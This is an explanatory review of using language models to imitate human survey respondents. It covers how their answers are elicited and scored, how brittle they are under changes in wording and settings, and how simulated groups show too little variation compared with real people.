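# Brittleness and stock answers in language models that imitate people, and the effect of training on model-generated text

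## How a language model is made to answer as a person, and how the match is measured

Large language models are computer programs that predict text. A model told that it is a 60-year-old farmer from Iowa will answer a survey question as such a farmer might plausibly answer it. Since about 2022, social scientists have generated thousands of such answers, either to rehearse interviews with real people or to replace them. In *Frontiers in Making up People*, a set of notes for a graduate seminar on forecasting, Recht (2026) mentions multiple startups and hundreds of research papers on the practice, and admits to not knowing why anyone thinks it is a good idea.

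Whether using simulated respondents is a good idea depends on how closely their answers match those of real people, and some recent results are unfavorable. *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith et al., 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that synthetic surveys estimate public opinion poorly and are especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared two ways of generating simulated respondents with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and found that both diverged meaningfully from the human samples. "Match" can mean several things, however, and a model that matches people well in one sense can match them badly in another.

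### What a language model does

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022) gives an example: after "Can you come", a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one, and the reverse after "Can you eat". The software then draws one token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process, about a hundred times for a paragraph.

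Because a language model samples its output at random, one prompt can produce many different answers. Asking the same question a thousand times produces a distribution of answers, which researchers usually compare with people's answers.

A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the more likely answers. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. If three possible answers have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 turns them into 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and 2 turns them into 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the most likely answer comes up every time. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (Cummins, 2025) explains two other settings, which exclude the least likely tokens. Top-k keeps only the k most likely tokens, and top-p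 keeps the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds p.

A base model has learned only to predict text. It continues documents, so if you give it a survey question, it may well write a second one, as a questionnaire would. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which means all later training. They show it examples of instructions carried out well (instruction tuning) and raise the probability of answers that human or model judges rate higher (preference training). The GPT-3 model that Argyle and colleagues used was a base model. Most later studies use assistants, although *AI-generated survey data*, an online overview of the field, recommends base models for simulating opinion on the ground that preference training shifts and narrows the views a model expresses.

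### From a prompt to a distribution of answers

A persona prompt is the text that tells the model whom to answer as. Here is a short one, in the style that Argyle and colleagues used with GPT-3:

> I am 52 years old. I am female. Racially, I am white. Politically, I am a weak Democrat. I attend church. In 2016, I voted for

In an invented example, a base model continuing the sentence gives "Hillary" a probability of 0.35, "Clinton" 0.13, "Donald" 0.08 and "Trump" 0.04, with the remaining 0.40 spread over words like "the" that name no candidate. Argyle and colleagues add up the probabilities of the tokens for each candidate, which here gives 0.48 for Clinton and 0.12 for Trump. They then drop the other words and rescale the two totals to sum to 1, which gives an 80 percent chance of a Clinton vote and a 20 percent chance of a Trump vote.

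With an assistant, the prompt is usually an instruction, and the answer is often a number. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, took 57 surveys about personal care products and gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash the demographic details of the consumers who had answered them. They showed the models each product and asked them to rate how likely they were to buy it with a single whole number from 1 to 5. The models mostly replied 3, occasionally 2 or 4, and almost never 1 or 5, whereas the real consumers had mostly answered 4 or 5.

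Results were similar at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5, so changing the temperature did not help much. One possible reason is that raising the temperature only partly evens out a model's probabilities. If a model gives the answer 3 a probability of 0.95 and the answer 4 a probability of 0.05, it will still answer 3 about 88 percent of the time at a temperature of 1.5, and no temperature will make 4 the more common answer.

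### Silicon samples, digital twins and user simulators

To simulate a whole population, researchers write many persona prompts, and the resulting set of simulated respondents is called a silicon sample. The personas need not describe real people, as long as their mix of ages, incomes and other traits resembles that of the population of interest. Academics mostly propose using silicon samples before a study, to find out which questions or treatments are worth paying to test on people. Gligorić, in *Valid Survey Response Simulations*, puts the price of a four-week survey at $20,000 and suggests trying different wordings of a question on simulated respondents first. Firms want to learn about their customers faster and at lower cost. Cummins lists Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics among the companies that market synthetic respondents to supplement or replace human ones.

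A digital twin imitates one real individual. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) defines its task as answering new questions as that individual would. This takes a lot of data about the person. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) paid 2,058 Americans to answer more than 500 questions over four sessions, about two and a half hours per person. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 US adults for about two hours each. Researchers hope this detail will restore the variety that a handful of demographic facts leaves out. Investors are hopeful too. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, a large test of twins led from Columbia University, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) report that a startup based on the interview work recently raised $100 million. They also mention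 proposals for twins that would negotiate or go on dates on their owner's behalf.

In a user simulator, the model plays the human side of a conversation, usually so that developers can test or train another model without hiring people to talk to it. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) reran ten user studies of assistants with simulated participants. It compared the findings with the originals by cosine similarity, a score of how close two texts are in meaning, and reported averages between 0.82 and 0.91 depending on the type of study. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because GPT-4o had first summarised both sets of findings, and two summaries written by the same model to answer the same research question will be somewhat similar whatever the participants did.

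### The founding experiment

Argyle and colleagues named silicon sampling and ran its first extensive test in a paper that appeared as a preprint in September 2022 and in the journal *Political Analysis* in 2023. They used GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and the American National Election Studies (ANES), a leading academic survey of US public opinion.

People who write on the internet are not representative of the electorate, so GPT-3's unprompted voting preferences would be of little use. Argyle and colleagues therefore took voters' backgrounds from the ANES survey. The share of the population that votes V is the sum, over all backgrounds B, of P(V|B) × P(B), where P(V|B) is the probability of vote V given background B, and P(B) is the share of the population with that background. The ANES supplies P(B), so GPT-3 only has to estimate P(V|B) accurately.

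"Out of One, Many" used up to ten facts about each respondent in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 American National Election Studies to write a first-person backstory. These facts included race, gender, age, church attendance, ideology and party. The paper then recorded the probability that GPT-3, given the backstory, assigned to a vote for the Republican candidate.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Correlation with reported votes | Votes matched |
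|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 0.90 | 85% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 0.92 | 87% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 0.94 | 89% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it did not include the result of the 2020 election. The correlations are tetrachoric, which means they treat each yes-or-no vote as showing whether some underlying, normally distributed quantity is above a threshold. This generally gives a higher figure than an ordinary correlation. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches expected by chance, was still good, at 0.69, 0.73 and 0.77 for the three elections.

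But the backstory usually included the voter's party, and a strong Republican's vote is easy to guess. Among strong partisans the correlation was 0.99 or higher in all three years. Among pure independents it was 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02, and in 2020 GPT-3 matched 53 percent of their votes, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues reply that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. When they also removed both party and ideology from the backstory, the remaining eight facts together still predicted votes better than any single fact did. Even so, much of the headline correlation probably comes from party.

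Argyle and colleagues ran two other tests. In one, GPT-3 wrote lists of four words describing Democrats or Republicans. Human judges thought that 61.2 percent of its lists were written by people, compared with 61.7 percent of the lists that people had written. In the other, GPT-3 received eleven of a respondent's answers from the 2016 survey and supplied a twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of answers (Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1) was on average only 0.026 lower than in the human data, though overestimates and underestimates cancel out in this average. Argyle and colleagues did not claim that GPT-3 could reproduce a particular individual.

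### Measuring the match

Digital twins have to reproduce individuals, so evaluating them takes more measures than a comparison of vote shares. For example, if five people answer a question on a five-point scale with 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the mean is 3. The variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4) / 5 = 2, and the standard deviation is the square root of that, about 1.41. A model that answers 3 for everyone matches the mean but has a variance of 0.

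The error in the average is the simulated mean minus the human mean. Peng and colleagues divide it by the standard deviation of the human answers so that errors can be compared across questions with different scales.

The ratio of standard deviations is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the human answers. A ratio below 1 means the simulated answers vary less than the human ones, which is called under-dispersion.

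To get the correlation across people, researchers take one question, pair each person's answer with the answer of that person's twin, and correlate the pairs. The result is close to 0 if the twins' answers do not reflect differences between people. Some studies instead correlate across questions within each person. Peng and colleagues warn that this can give much higher figures. A model can score well on this measure without information about a particular person, for example by guessing that they agree more with "honesty matters" than with "theft is fine".

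Individual accuracy is 1 minus the average absolute difference between a person's answers and the simulated ones, with each difference divided by the range of its scale. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulated answer is 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.833. For categories with no distance between them, such as religions, accuracy is the share of exact matches.

Here is how three imaginary models do on the five people above.

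| Model's answers | Error in the average | Ratio of standard deviations | Correlation across people | Individual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 0 | undefined, counted as 0 | 0.70 |
| drawn at random from 1 to 5 (long-run values) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 2, 2, 3, 4, 4 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The average does not distinguish them. The model that always answers 3 has no information about anyone, yet it scores 0.70, well above random guessing. An accuracy figure therefore means little without the score that uninformed guessing would get. On the questions that Peng and colleagues used, random answers scored 0.629. Park and colleagues, working with the General Social Survey, a standard US questionnaire, found that random guessing matched 35 percent of answers and that giving everyone the sample's most common answer matched 59.3 percent. In the 2026 revision of their study,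 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, given only demographic facts, matched 60.4 percent, about one point more than giving everyone the most common answer.

Accuracy and correlation can part company too. Peng and colleagues imagine two people who answer 2 and 4. If their twins answer 3 and 3, each is one point off. If the twins answer 3 and 5, each is still one point off, but now they have the two people in the right order. Something similar happened with the shampoo-buyers who mostly answered 3 (or whatever the personal care products were). Maier and colleagues found that the occasional 2s and 4s were enough to recover about 80 percent of the highest correlation with real product ratings that noise in the human data allows. Yet the overlap between GPT-4o's distribution of answers and the human one was 0.26 on a scale where 1 is identical. (That score is 1 minus the largest gap between the two cumulative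 distributions.)

Perfect accuracy is out of reach because people do not always give the same answer twice. Toubia and colleagues asked their participants 88 of the questions again at least two weeks later, and the second answers matched the first with an accuracy of 81.72 percent. Park and colleagues got 79.5 percent. Many studies divide a model's accuracy by this test-retest figure. Twins that score 72 percent on the questions of Toubia and colleagues then have a normalised accuracy of 72 / 81.72, or 88 percent. Both numbers are legitimate, but the normalised one sounds much better, and it still includes the answers that an uninformed guess would have got right.

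Brittleness means that a model makes large errors after changes that would not trouble a human respondent, such as a new order of the answer options, or fails to react to changes that would affect a person's answer. A stock answer is the generic response a model gives where people would give many different ones, and the model that always answers 3 is the extreme case. Model collapse is the loss of rare answers, and later of quality, when developers train each new model on the previous model's text, though definitions vary.

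Four claims each need their own evidence: that models already answer too much alike, that their text fills the web, that the next models learn from it, and that simulated people therefore grow more uniform with every generation. The questions here are how brittle and how uniform the imitations are, and whether training on model-generated text makes them worse.

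## Brittleness under changed wording, settings and unfamiliar questions

A language model's answers can shift a lot when someone rephrases a prompt without changing its content, yet stay almost the same when a changed word reverses the prompt's meaning. This pattern is odd, even though some dependence on wording is to be expected. Survey researchers have long known that the wording of a question, its place in the questionnaire and even the interviewer can shift people's answers. Models also tend to be less accurate on questions whose answers nobody has published yet.

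### Answers that change when nothing relevant has

Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, prompted ten models to act as shoppers, such as a 59-year-old professor with a high income. They showed each simulated shopper a customer's message, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers", and asked whether the shopper would be interested in the product too. A shoe company might use such answers to test whether shoppers prefer sneakers or boots.

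As a check, they split 50 paraphrases of the sneaker message in half and compared the two halves. Because both halves were about sneakers, a standard statistical test with a 5 percent error rate should find a preference about 5 percent of the time. With some combinations of shoppers and paraphrases, it found a preference more than 80 percent of the time.

The standard tests go wrong because they treat each shopper as separate evidence. The shoppers are all the same model, and a phrase that makes one of them likelier to say yes tends to do the same to the rest. Helm and Priebe write the log-odds that shopper i says yes to paraphrase j as the sum

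bᵢ + uⱼ + eᵢⱼ

where bᵢ is the shopper's general willingness to buy, uⱼ is the effect of the paraphrase on every shopper, and eᵢⱼ is its extra effect on this one. Adding shoppers averages out eᵢⱼ but leaves uⱼ untouched, so a bigger sample only makes the test surer of an accident of phrasing.

Their own test treats each paraphrase, rather than each shopper, as one observation. For each paraphrase, it averages the difference between the two messages over all the shoppers. It then checks how often randomly swapping the message labels within paraphrases gives an overall difference as large as the real one. The test needs many paraphrases. With five, there are only 32 ways to swap the labels, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, and no difference could be significant at the 5 percent level. Even with a valid test, the result can depend on the choice of model. When Helm and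 Priebe compared sneakers with boots, the size and even the direction of the preference varied between models of the same family.

Rephrasing a persona prompt can also change how well a model reproduces human findings. *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026) compares three wordings of one persona prompt, all containing the same facts. Across the three wordings, DeepSeek V3.2's score for reproducing the findings varied by 13.3 percentage points on one human experiment and by 1.3 points on another. A researcher probably could not have known beforehand which experiment would be more sensitive to the wording.

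Researchers make other choices besides wording. Cummins took 85 people who had filled in two questionnaires, one on whether people generally get what they deserve and one on gut feelings toward Black and white Americans, and simulated them in 252 ways. He used nine models at various temperatures or levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 28 combinations. He ran each combination with three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions (28 × 3 × 3 = 252).

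The correlation between the two questionnaires was 0.26 among the real people and ranged from −0.40 to 0.78 among the simulated people, depending on the configuration. The closest configuration, GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1, gave 0.24. Raising the temperature alone to 1.5 gave −0.18, and lowering it to 0.5 gave 0.00. A researcher could therefore report a positive correlation between belief in a just world and racial preference, a negative one, or none, and could defend the settings in each case.

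The human correlation is itself uncertain, because it comes from only 85 people. When Cummins repeatedly split them into two halves, one half's correlation typically differed from the other's by 0.24. The simulations were typically off by 0.26, which is hardly worse. But chance in who was sampled does not explain why the configurations disagree with each other, since they all imitate the same 85 people. Randomness in the models' output does not explain much of the disagreement either, because the configurations with a temperature of zero covered the whole range from −0.40 to 0.78 on their own. The configuration that most often beat the human half-samples contained no demographic information, even though the method is based on supplying it.

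Cummins then reran one task from the founding experiment, in which a model predicts a respondent's missing survey answer from their other answers. He tested 66 configurations on 500 of the respondents. Thirteen produced too few usable answers, partly because models refused to guess someone's race, gender or age. In the other 53, the correlation between the human and simulated patterns of association ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The original GPT-3 data score 0.72 on this measure, so Argyle and colleagues' configuration was better than typical, but not unusually so.

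Most of these models are now old, but newer ones have the problem too. Huang and Lee (2026), in *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, gave GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash six facts about each of 340 respondents to the 2022 General Social Survey and had the models predict two attitudes to vaccines. Of the real respondents, 4 percent disagreed that vaccines are safe. The simulated respondents were too trusting or too suspicious depending on the model, with GPT-5.4-mini predicting that none would disagree and Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicting that 34 percent would.

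Huang and Lee also moved the respondent's party to the top of the profile and rewrote the casual prompt as a formal survey record, neither of which added information about the respondent. On the other question, about confidence in federal oversight of COVID-19 vaccines, the two changes together raised agreement with the real individuals by 0.18 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.13 for Claude and 0.07 for Gemini. Agreement was measured with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, and the gain for Gemini may be noise. Averaged over the different positions for party, the formal style also improved Claude's agreement with individuals but worsened its overall distribution of answers. An ordinary regression on the same six facts beat the models on agreement in four of six comparisons and roughly tied in the other two.

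The same prompt can produce different answers over time because the developer may change the model. In April 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo rated various political and social groups on a scale from 0 to 100 while playing respondents to the American National Election Studies. OpenAI updated the model in late June, and in July the same prompts produced noticeably milder ratings, with the lowest scores rising the most.

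### Answers that stay the same when the meaning changes

An early argument for replacing research participants with language models was that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 of those scenarios and changed the meaning of each by altering a few words, or sometimes a single letter. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical), and had four models rate both sets.

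One scenario describes a person who campaigns to release "wrongfully convicted prisoners". People rated this 2.60 on average, and GPT-4o-mini rated it 3.86. With "rightfully" in place of "wrongfully", the human average fell to −1.35, but GPT-4o-mini's rating fell only to 3.81.

| Who rated | Average change after rewording | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios |
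|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | | |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |

These models would have seemed nearly perfect if tested only on the original scenarios. Centaur's developers made it by training Llama 3.1 on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments, specifically to imitate participants, but the extra training made almost no difference on these scenarios.

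Some of the reworded scenarios are closer to jokes than to moral questions, such as one in which a person closes the elevator door on an elderly mosquito. Schröder and colleagues warned both people and models that strange wording was not a mistake, but people may not have a settled view about a case like this, and they disagreed more over the reworded scenarios than over most of the originals. The evidence is also weaker for Llama and Centaur, whose ratings moved about half as far as people's, than for the two OpenAI models. All four models are now old, and a current one may well get the scenario about the prisoners right. Even so, a high correlation with people's ratings on well-known test items does not show that a model will still match people when the items change.

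### Questions whose answers are not already public

A similar worry applies to opinion polls. Pollsters have published thousands of results on whether Americans approve of Donald Trump, and a model trained on the web could easily have learned them. In practice, though, a simulated poll would be used to ask new questions.

The most thorough public tests come from Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people and so has a commercial interest in the results. But Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, tried to give the method its best chance. They drew 1,000 adult citizens from census data and used regressions on about 15,000 of Verasight's own interviews to predict traits such as each person's party, ideology and past vote. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each simulated person was to give each answer to 16 questions. The prompt included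 rough rates of "don't know" replies for different kinds of question.

The simulated poll missed the real figures by 1.8 percentage points on which party people would vote for in the congressional elections, and by 2.1 on Trump's approval. These errors are close to what a fresh poll of 1,000 people would produce by chance. The average error over all 16 questions was 6.6 points. The error was 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the US strike in Venezuela in January 2026, 11.0 on a choice between budget options, and 8.8 on statehood for Washington, DC. An earlier Verasight test with GPT-5.2 had an average error of 14.5 points on 52 questions, most of which were not about politics.

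Increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7, so sample size was not the problem. Combining GPT with Claude left the error about the same. Adding current news to the prompt increased the error on most questions, because the simulated people's answers all shifted toward whatever the news summary implied about the public. Having the model reason step by step through each person's profile cut the error from about 8.0 points to 6.7.

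Party loyalty nearly determines the answers to the popular questions, so a model that knew each person's party would predict them well without having memorized them. Morris and colleagues report that party, ideology and past vote explain over 95 percent of the variation in presidential approval and congressional vote. Predictions were also not consistently more accurate on familiar topics. The error was 4.6 points on a question about US military operations in Iran but 9.2 points on one about deporting all undocumented immigrants, even though deportation is not a new topic. Some of the error also comes from the predicted attitudes rather than from GPT-5.4.

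Ruling out memory requires testing a model on outcomes that do not exist yet. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* reports such a test. Five weeks before the November 2026 elections, the company froze its forecasts for 14 competitive Senate races, based on 1,000 simulated voters per state and OpenAI's GPT-6-sol. It later compared these forecasts and polling averages from the same day with the preliminary results.

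| | Simulated voters | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the two parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean toward Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared miss, which gives large misses more weight. An error in the margin is twice the error in each candidate's share, because each point one candidate gains is lost by the other. The 8.3 points therefore amount to about 4 points per candidate and are not directly comparable with the 2.1 for Trump's approval.

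The simulated voters were less accurate than the polls, but by less than the headline might suggest. Fourteen races are few, the polls were not good either, and both missed in the same direction. Elections are also about the most favorable subject for the method, because the parties are well known and there is a previous result to calibrate on, which Verasight used. Doing worse than the polls even there is a poor sign for questions about the budget. Verasight's interest in the result is a reason for some caution, though Pew, a nonprofit, also found that synthetic surveys estimate opinion poorly.

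### Why a text predictor would behave this way

Schröder and colleagues argue that because a language model learns from text alone, we should expect it to do well on text worded like its training data, but not necessarily on text that is similar only in meaning. "Wrongfully convicted prisoners" and "rightfully convicted prisoners" are nearly the same string of tokens. If the training data contain plenty of praise for campaigns to free wrongfully convicted prisoners, some of that praise will carry over to campaigns to free rightfully convicted ones. The same argument applies to the sneakers example, since two paraphrases with the same meaning are still different strings and can have different continuations.

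This explanation is too simple to cover every case. In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) examined a case where a model does represent the difference in meaning. They studied the realization effect, a finding about gamblers and investors. People tend to take more risk while a losing bet is still open, hoping to get back to even, and less once the loss is settled and the money has left their account.

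Walsh and Barkett described such situations to 25 models, asked for a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs, and collected about 54,000 responses. The models reacted to how the situation was framed, but not as people do. They wagered more after larger settled losses, whereas people wager less.

Walsh and Barkett then examined the activations of one small model, Google's Gemma 3 4B. Activations are the long lists of numbers a model computes from its input at each layer. They took 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was open or settled, and subtracted the average activations for the open prompts from the average for the settled ones, which gave a direction in the space of activations. On 756 further pairs, the settled prompt lay further along that direction 91 percent of the time, so the activations carried information about whether the outcome was settled. But pushing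 the activations along the direction while the model was answering did not change the median wager at any strength, and pushing them the opposite way did not produce the opposite effect.

Gemma distinguished open from settled losses but, as far as this test shows, did not use the distinction when it picked a wager. The test covers one layer of one small model, and a different intervention might have changed the wagers. Still, the result casts doubt on the common reply that a smarter model will solve the problem by understanding the question better, because a model may understand the question without using that understanding in its answer.

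The other half of the explanation is recall. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) uses a game in which two players each ask for between 11 and 20 shekels. Each player gets what they ask for, plus 20 more if they ask for exactly one shekel less than the other. The obvious request is 20. If you expect the other player to ask for 20, you should ask for 19, and if you expect 19, you should ask for 18. A player's request is therefore evidence of how many steps ahead they have thought. Of the 108 students who first played the game, 62 percent asked for 17 or 18.

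Gao and colleagues ran the game 1,000 times on each of eight models in early 2024. Except for GPT-3.5, whose answers were more scattered than people's, the advanced models mostly chose 19 or 20. Telling the models to play as a human or as a rational player, or giving the rules in Chinese instead of English, changed some models' answers considerably. But GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus gave the same answers as in the basic game when they played a variant where a player who asks for 20 also gets the bonus if the other asks for 11. Among people, 47 percent chose 19 in this variant, compared with 12 percent in the basic game.

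This is surprising because earlier studies had found models reasoning at least as deeply as people in the "beauty contest", a much more famous game that measures the same thing. (Players try to guess a fraction, often two-thirds, of the average guess.) So Gao and colleagues asked the models to recite the instructions of both games. The models got the beauty contest right 75 to 100 percent of the time and the shekel game almost never. That fits the idea that models behave like people in situations where their training data describes how people behave.

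This does not prove that the models relied on recall, since the evidence comes from only two games and the models had other problems. Some misunderstood the bonus rule, and Claude 3 Opus said its high requests were a way of being fair to the other player, which sounds more like an effect of assistant training than of memory. But few studies can rule out recall. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared a model's predictions for new scenarios with predictions made by people.

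### Whether tuning the prompt in advance solves it

One reply to these results is that the researchers used bad prompts. If some configurations work and others do not, one can use human data to find one that works, then apply it unchanged to new questions. Manning and Horton (2025), in *General Social Agents*, tried this on the same game that Gao and colleagues' models had done badly on, and it worked fairly well.

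Left to itself, GPT-4o chose 19 shekels 87 percent of the time. Manning and Horton wrote ten prompts based on the theory of the game, most of which told the model how many steps ahead it thinks. They then looked for the mixture of prompts whose answers best matched the original students. Nearly half the weight went to a player who varies between one, two and three steps, and a third to one who varies between none and five. The distance between the simulated and human distributions fell from 2.7 to 0.3. (The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions.)

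A good fit to the tuning data is little evidence that a model will do well in other settings. Manning and Horton showed this with ten deliberately silly prompts of the form "You always pick 17", one for each number, mixed in the right proportions. The mixture matched the students' choices perfectly but did worse than the untuned model on two variants of the game, because each prompt fixes the choice whatever the rules are. The mixture based on theory cut the distance from human choices by 84 percent on one variant and 71 percent on the other.

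They next froze the mixture and registered their plans before collecting data on games that nobody had played. On four new games with 955 participants, the mixture's error was 53 to 73 percent lower than the untuned model's. They also defined a family of 883,320 games by varying the range of numbers, the bonus and the rules, drew 1,500 at random, and had 4,500 people play them. On average, the tuned mixture gave 1.54 times as much probability to the choices people made as untuned GPT-4o did. It also did better than two standard models from game theory.

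This result is good evidence against the claim that language models can only imitate people in situations they have read about. Both authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose website hosts their simulated players, but they fixed the predictions before the human data came in. The result does not show that tuning a prompt would work for every kind of question. All the games involve picking a number for points, and economists already had a decent theory of how people play such games, but nobody has a comparable theory of what people think about, for example, statehood for Washington, DC.

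The evidence is less encouraging for survey questions. Cummins split his real participants in two, picked the configuration that best matched the first half, and tested it on the second. The error in the correlation between the two questionnaires rose from 0.003 to 0.381, while the score on the task from the founding experiment fell only from 0.877 to 0.804. The results probably differ because the questionnaire test had about 40 people in each half and the other had 250. So with enough human data, one can find settings that also work for new people answering the same questions.

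Settings that work best on one task can do poorly on new questions. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1.5 with full demographic detail performed best on the founding experiment's task, but on the correlation between the two questionnaires it did worse than about three-quarters of the alternatives, so choosing settings at random would have been better than reusing these.

Cummins recommends that researchers register the intended use, the human benchmark and the measure of success before they generate anything, and report how the result varies across all the settings they could reasonably have used. This would stop people from trying configurations until one gives the answer they like. It would not make the chosen configuration accurate. Verasight's Senate forecasts were also fixed in advance, and they were still inaccurate. Researchers have to ask real people a new survey question to find out whether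 a configuration is accurate on it. They can then use those answers to correct the simulated ones statistically, but they will already have spent part of the money that the simulation was meant to save.

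## Too little variation: simulated groups that give the same answer

Even when a simulation gets the average right, the simulated people may disagree with each other much less than real people do, or along different lines. In this invented example, half the respondents are Democrats and half are Republicans.

| | Democrats who say yes | Republicans who say yes | Everyone who says yes |
|---|---|---|---|
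| Real people | 70% | 40% | 55% |
| Simulated people | 100% | 10% | 55% |

The simulation matches the overall share exactly, but it leaves out the 30 percent of Democrats who say no and triples the gap between the parties. The ratio of standard deviations would not reveal this. If yes counts as 1 and no as 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share who say yes, so two samples with the same share always have the same variance (here 0.2475).

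The problem shows up only if we separate disagreement within the parties from the difference between them. The variance within the parties is the average of their two variances, which is (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.6) / 2 = 0.225 for the real people and (1 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.045 for the simulated ones. Disagreement within parties therefore makes up 91 percent of the real variance but 18 percent of the simulated variance.

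On questions with more than two answers, the total variation can shrink too, as it did with the simulated consumers who nearly always answered 3. Peng and colleagues also found too little variation among digital twins, even though the twins were based on much longer records.

### Why the spread matters

Simulated groups can easily miss rare answers. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (Li, Li and Qiu, 2025) reports that in the 2020 American National Election Studies, about 10 percent of respondents said the law should never permit abortion, and about 12 percent wanted to make all unauthorized immigrants felons and deport them. Millions of people hold these minority views, and anyone planning a campaign or a law would want to know that.

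Pollsters also learn from people who have no opinion. In an early test, Verasight compared several language models with a poll of 1,500 American adults. FlowingData's *Real polling asks real people unlike synthetic sampling* (2025) quotes the results, in which about 3 percent of the people chose "don't know" and even the best model almost never did. Missing that 3 percent hardly matters for a question about Donald Trump, but far more people may have no view on an obscure bill. In a later test with GPT-5.4, Verasight put rough "don't know" rates in the prompt. This may well have helped, but it means the model wasn't predicting those rates unaided.

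Too little variation also distorts significance tests, because they compare a difference with the variation among respondents. Suppose a firm shows each of two advertisements to a separate group of 200 people, and the average ratings differ by 0.1 on a five-point scale. If people's ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error of the difference is 1.2 × √(2/200) = 0.12, and the difference could easily be chance (p is about 0.4). If simulated ratings differ by the same 0.1 but have a standard deviation of only 0.4, the standard error is 0.04 and the difference looks real (p is about 0.01).

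This matters even to researchers who only want to try out a study before running it. They would need about 2,260 real people per advertisement to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference. If they relied on the simulation, they would recruit about 250 per advertisement and have about a 15 percent chance of detecting it.

Simulated groups that vary too little can also show the wrong relationships between people's traits and their opinions. One example is the simulated election-study respondents whose ratings became milder after OpenAI updated ChatGPT in 2023. Their average ratings could look like the human averages, though they varied less. But according to *Synthetic Voters Aren't Voters* (2026), an opinion piece in a trade magazine for political consultants, 48 percent of the relationships estimated from the simulated data differed significantly from the human ones. Nearly a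 third of the relationships that differed, or about 15 percent of all those tested, pointed in the opposite direction.

### The first reports

In 2023, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu tried to replicate 14 studies from Many Labs 2, a project in which psychologists had rerun well-known experiments on thousands of people. They used text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5, in place of people, and later published the work as *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*. They could not analyze six of the studies because GPT-3.5 gave the same answer in all or nearly all runs, which left nothing to compare. Three of the other eight (37.5 percent) reproduced the original experiments' results.

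They called this the "correct answer" effect, though many of the questions had no correct answer. When they asked about political orientation, GPT-3.5 identified as conservative in 99.6 percent of runs, but when they reversed the order of the options, it identified as liberal in 99.3 percent. The simulated conservatives and liberals both gave right-leaning answers to a questionnaire about morality. Nearly identical answers across runs are therefore not evidence that the model has a firm view, since reordering the options was enough to reverse them.

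In a follow-up, Park, Schoenegger and Zhu varied the demographic details that preceded the question, and the "correct answer" they tested persisted. This addresses the objection that running the same prompt a thousand times is more like asking one person a thousand times than like asking a thousand people.

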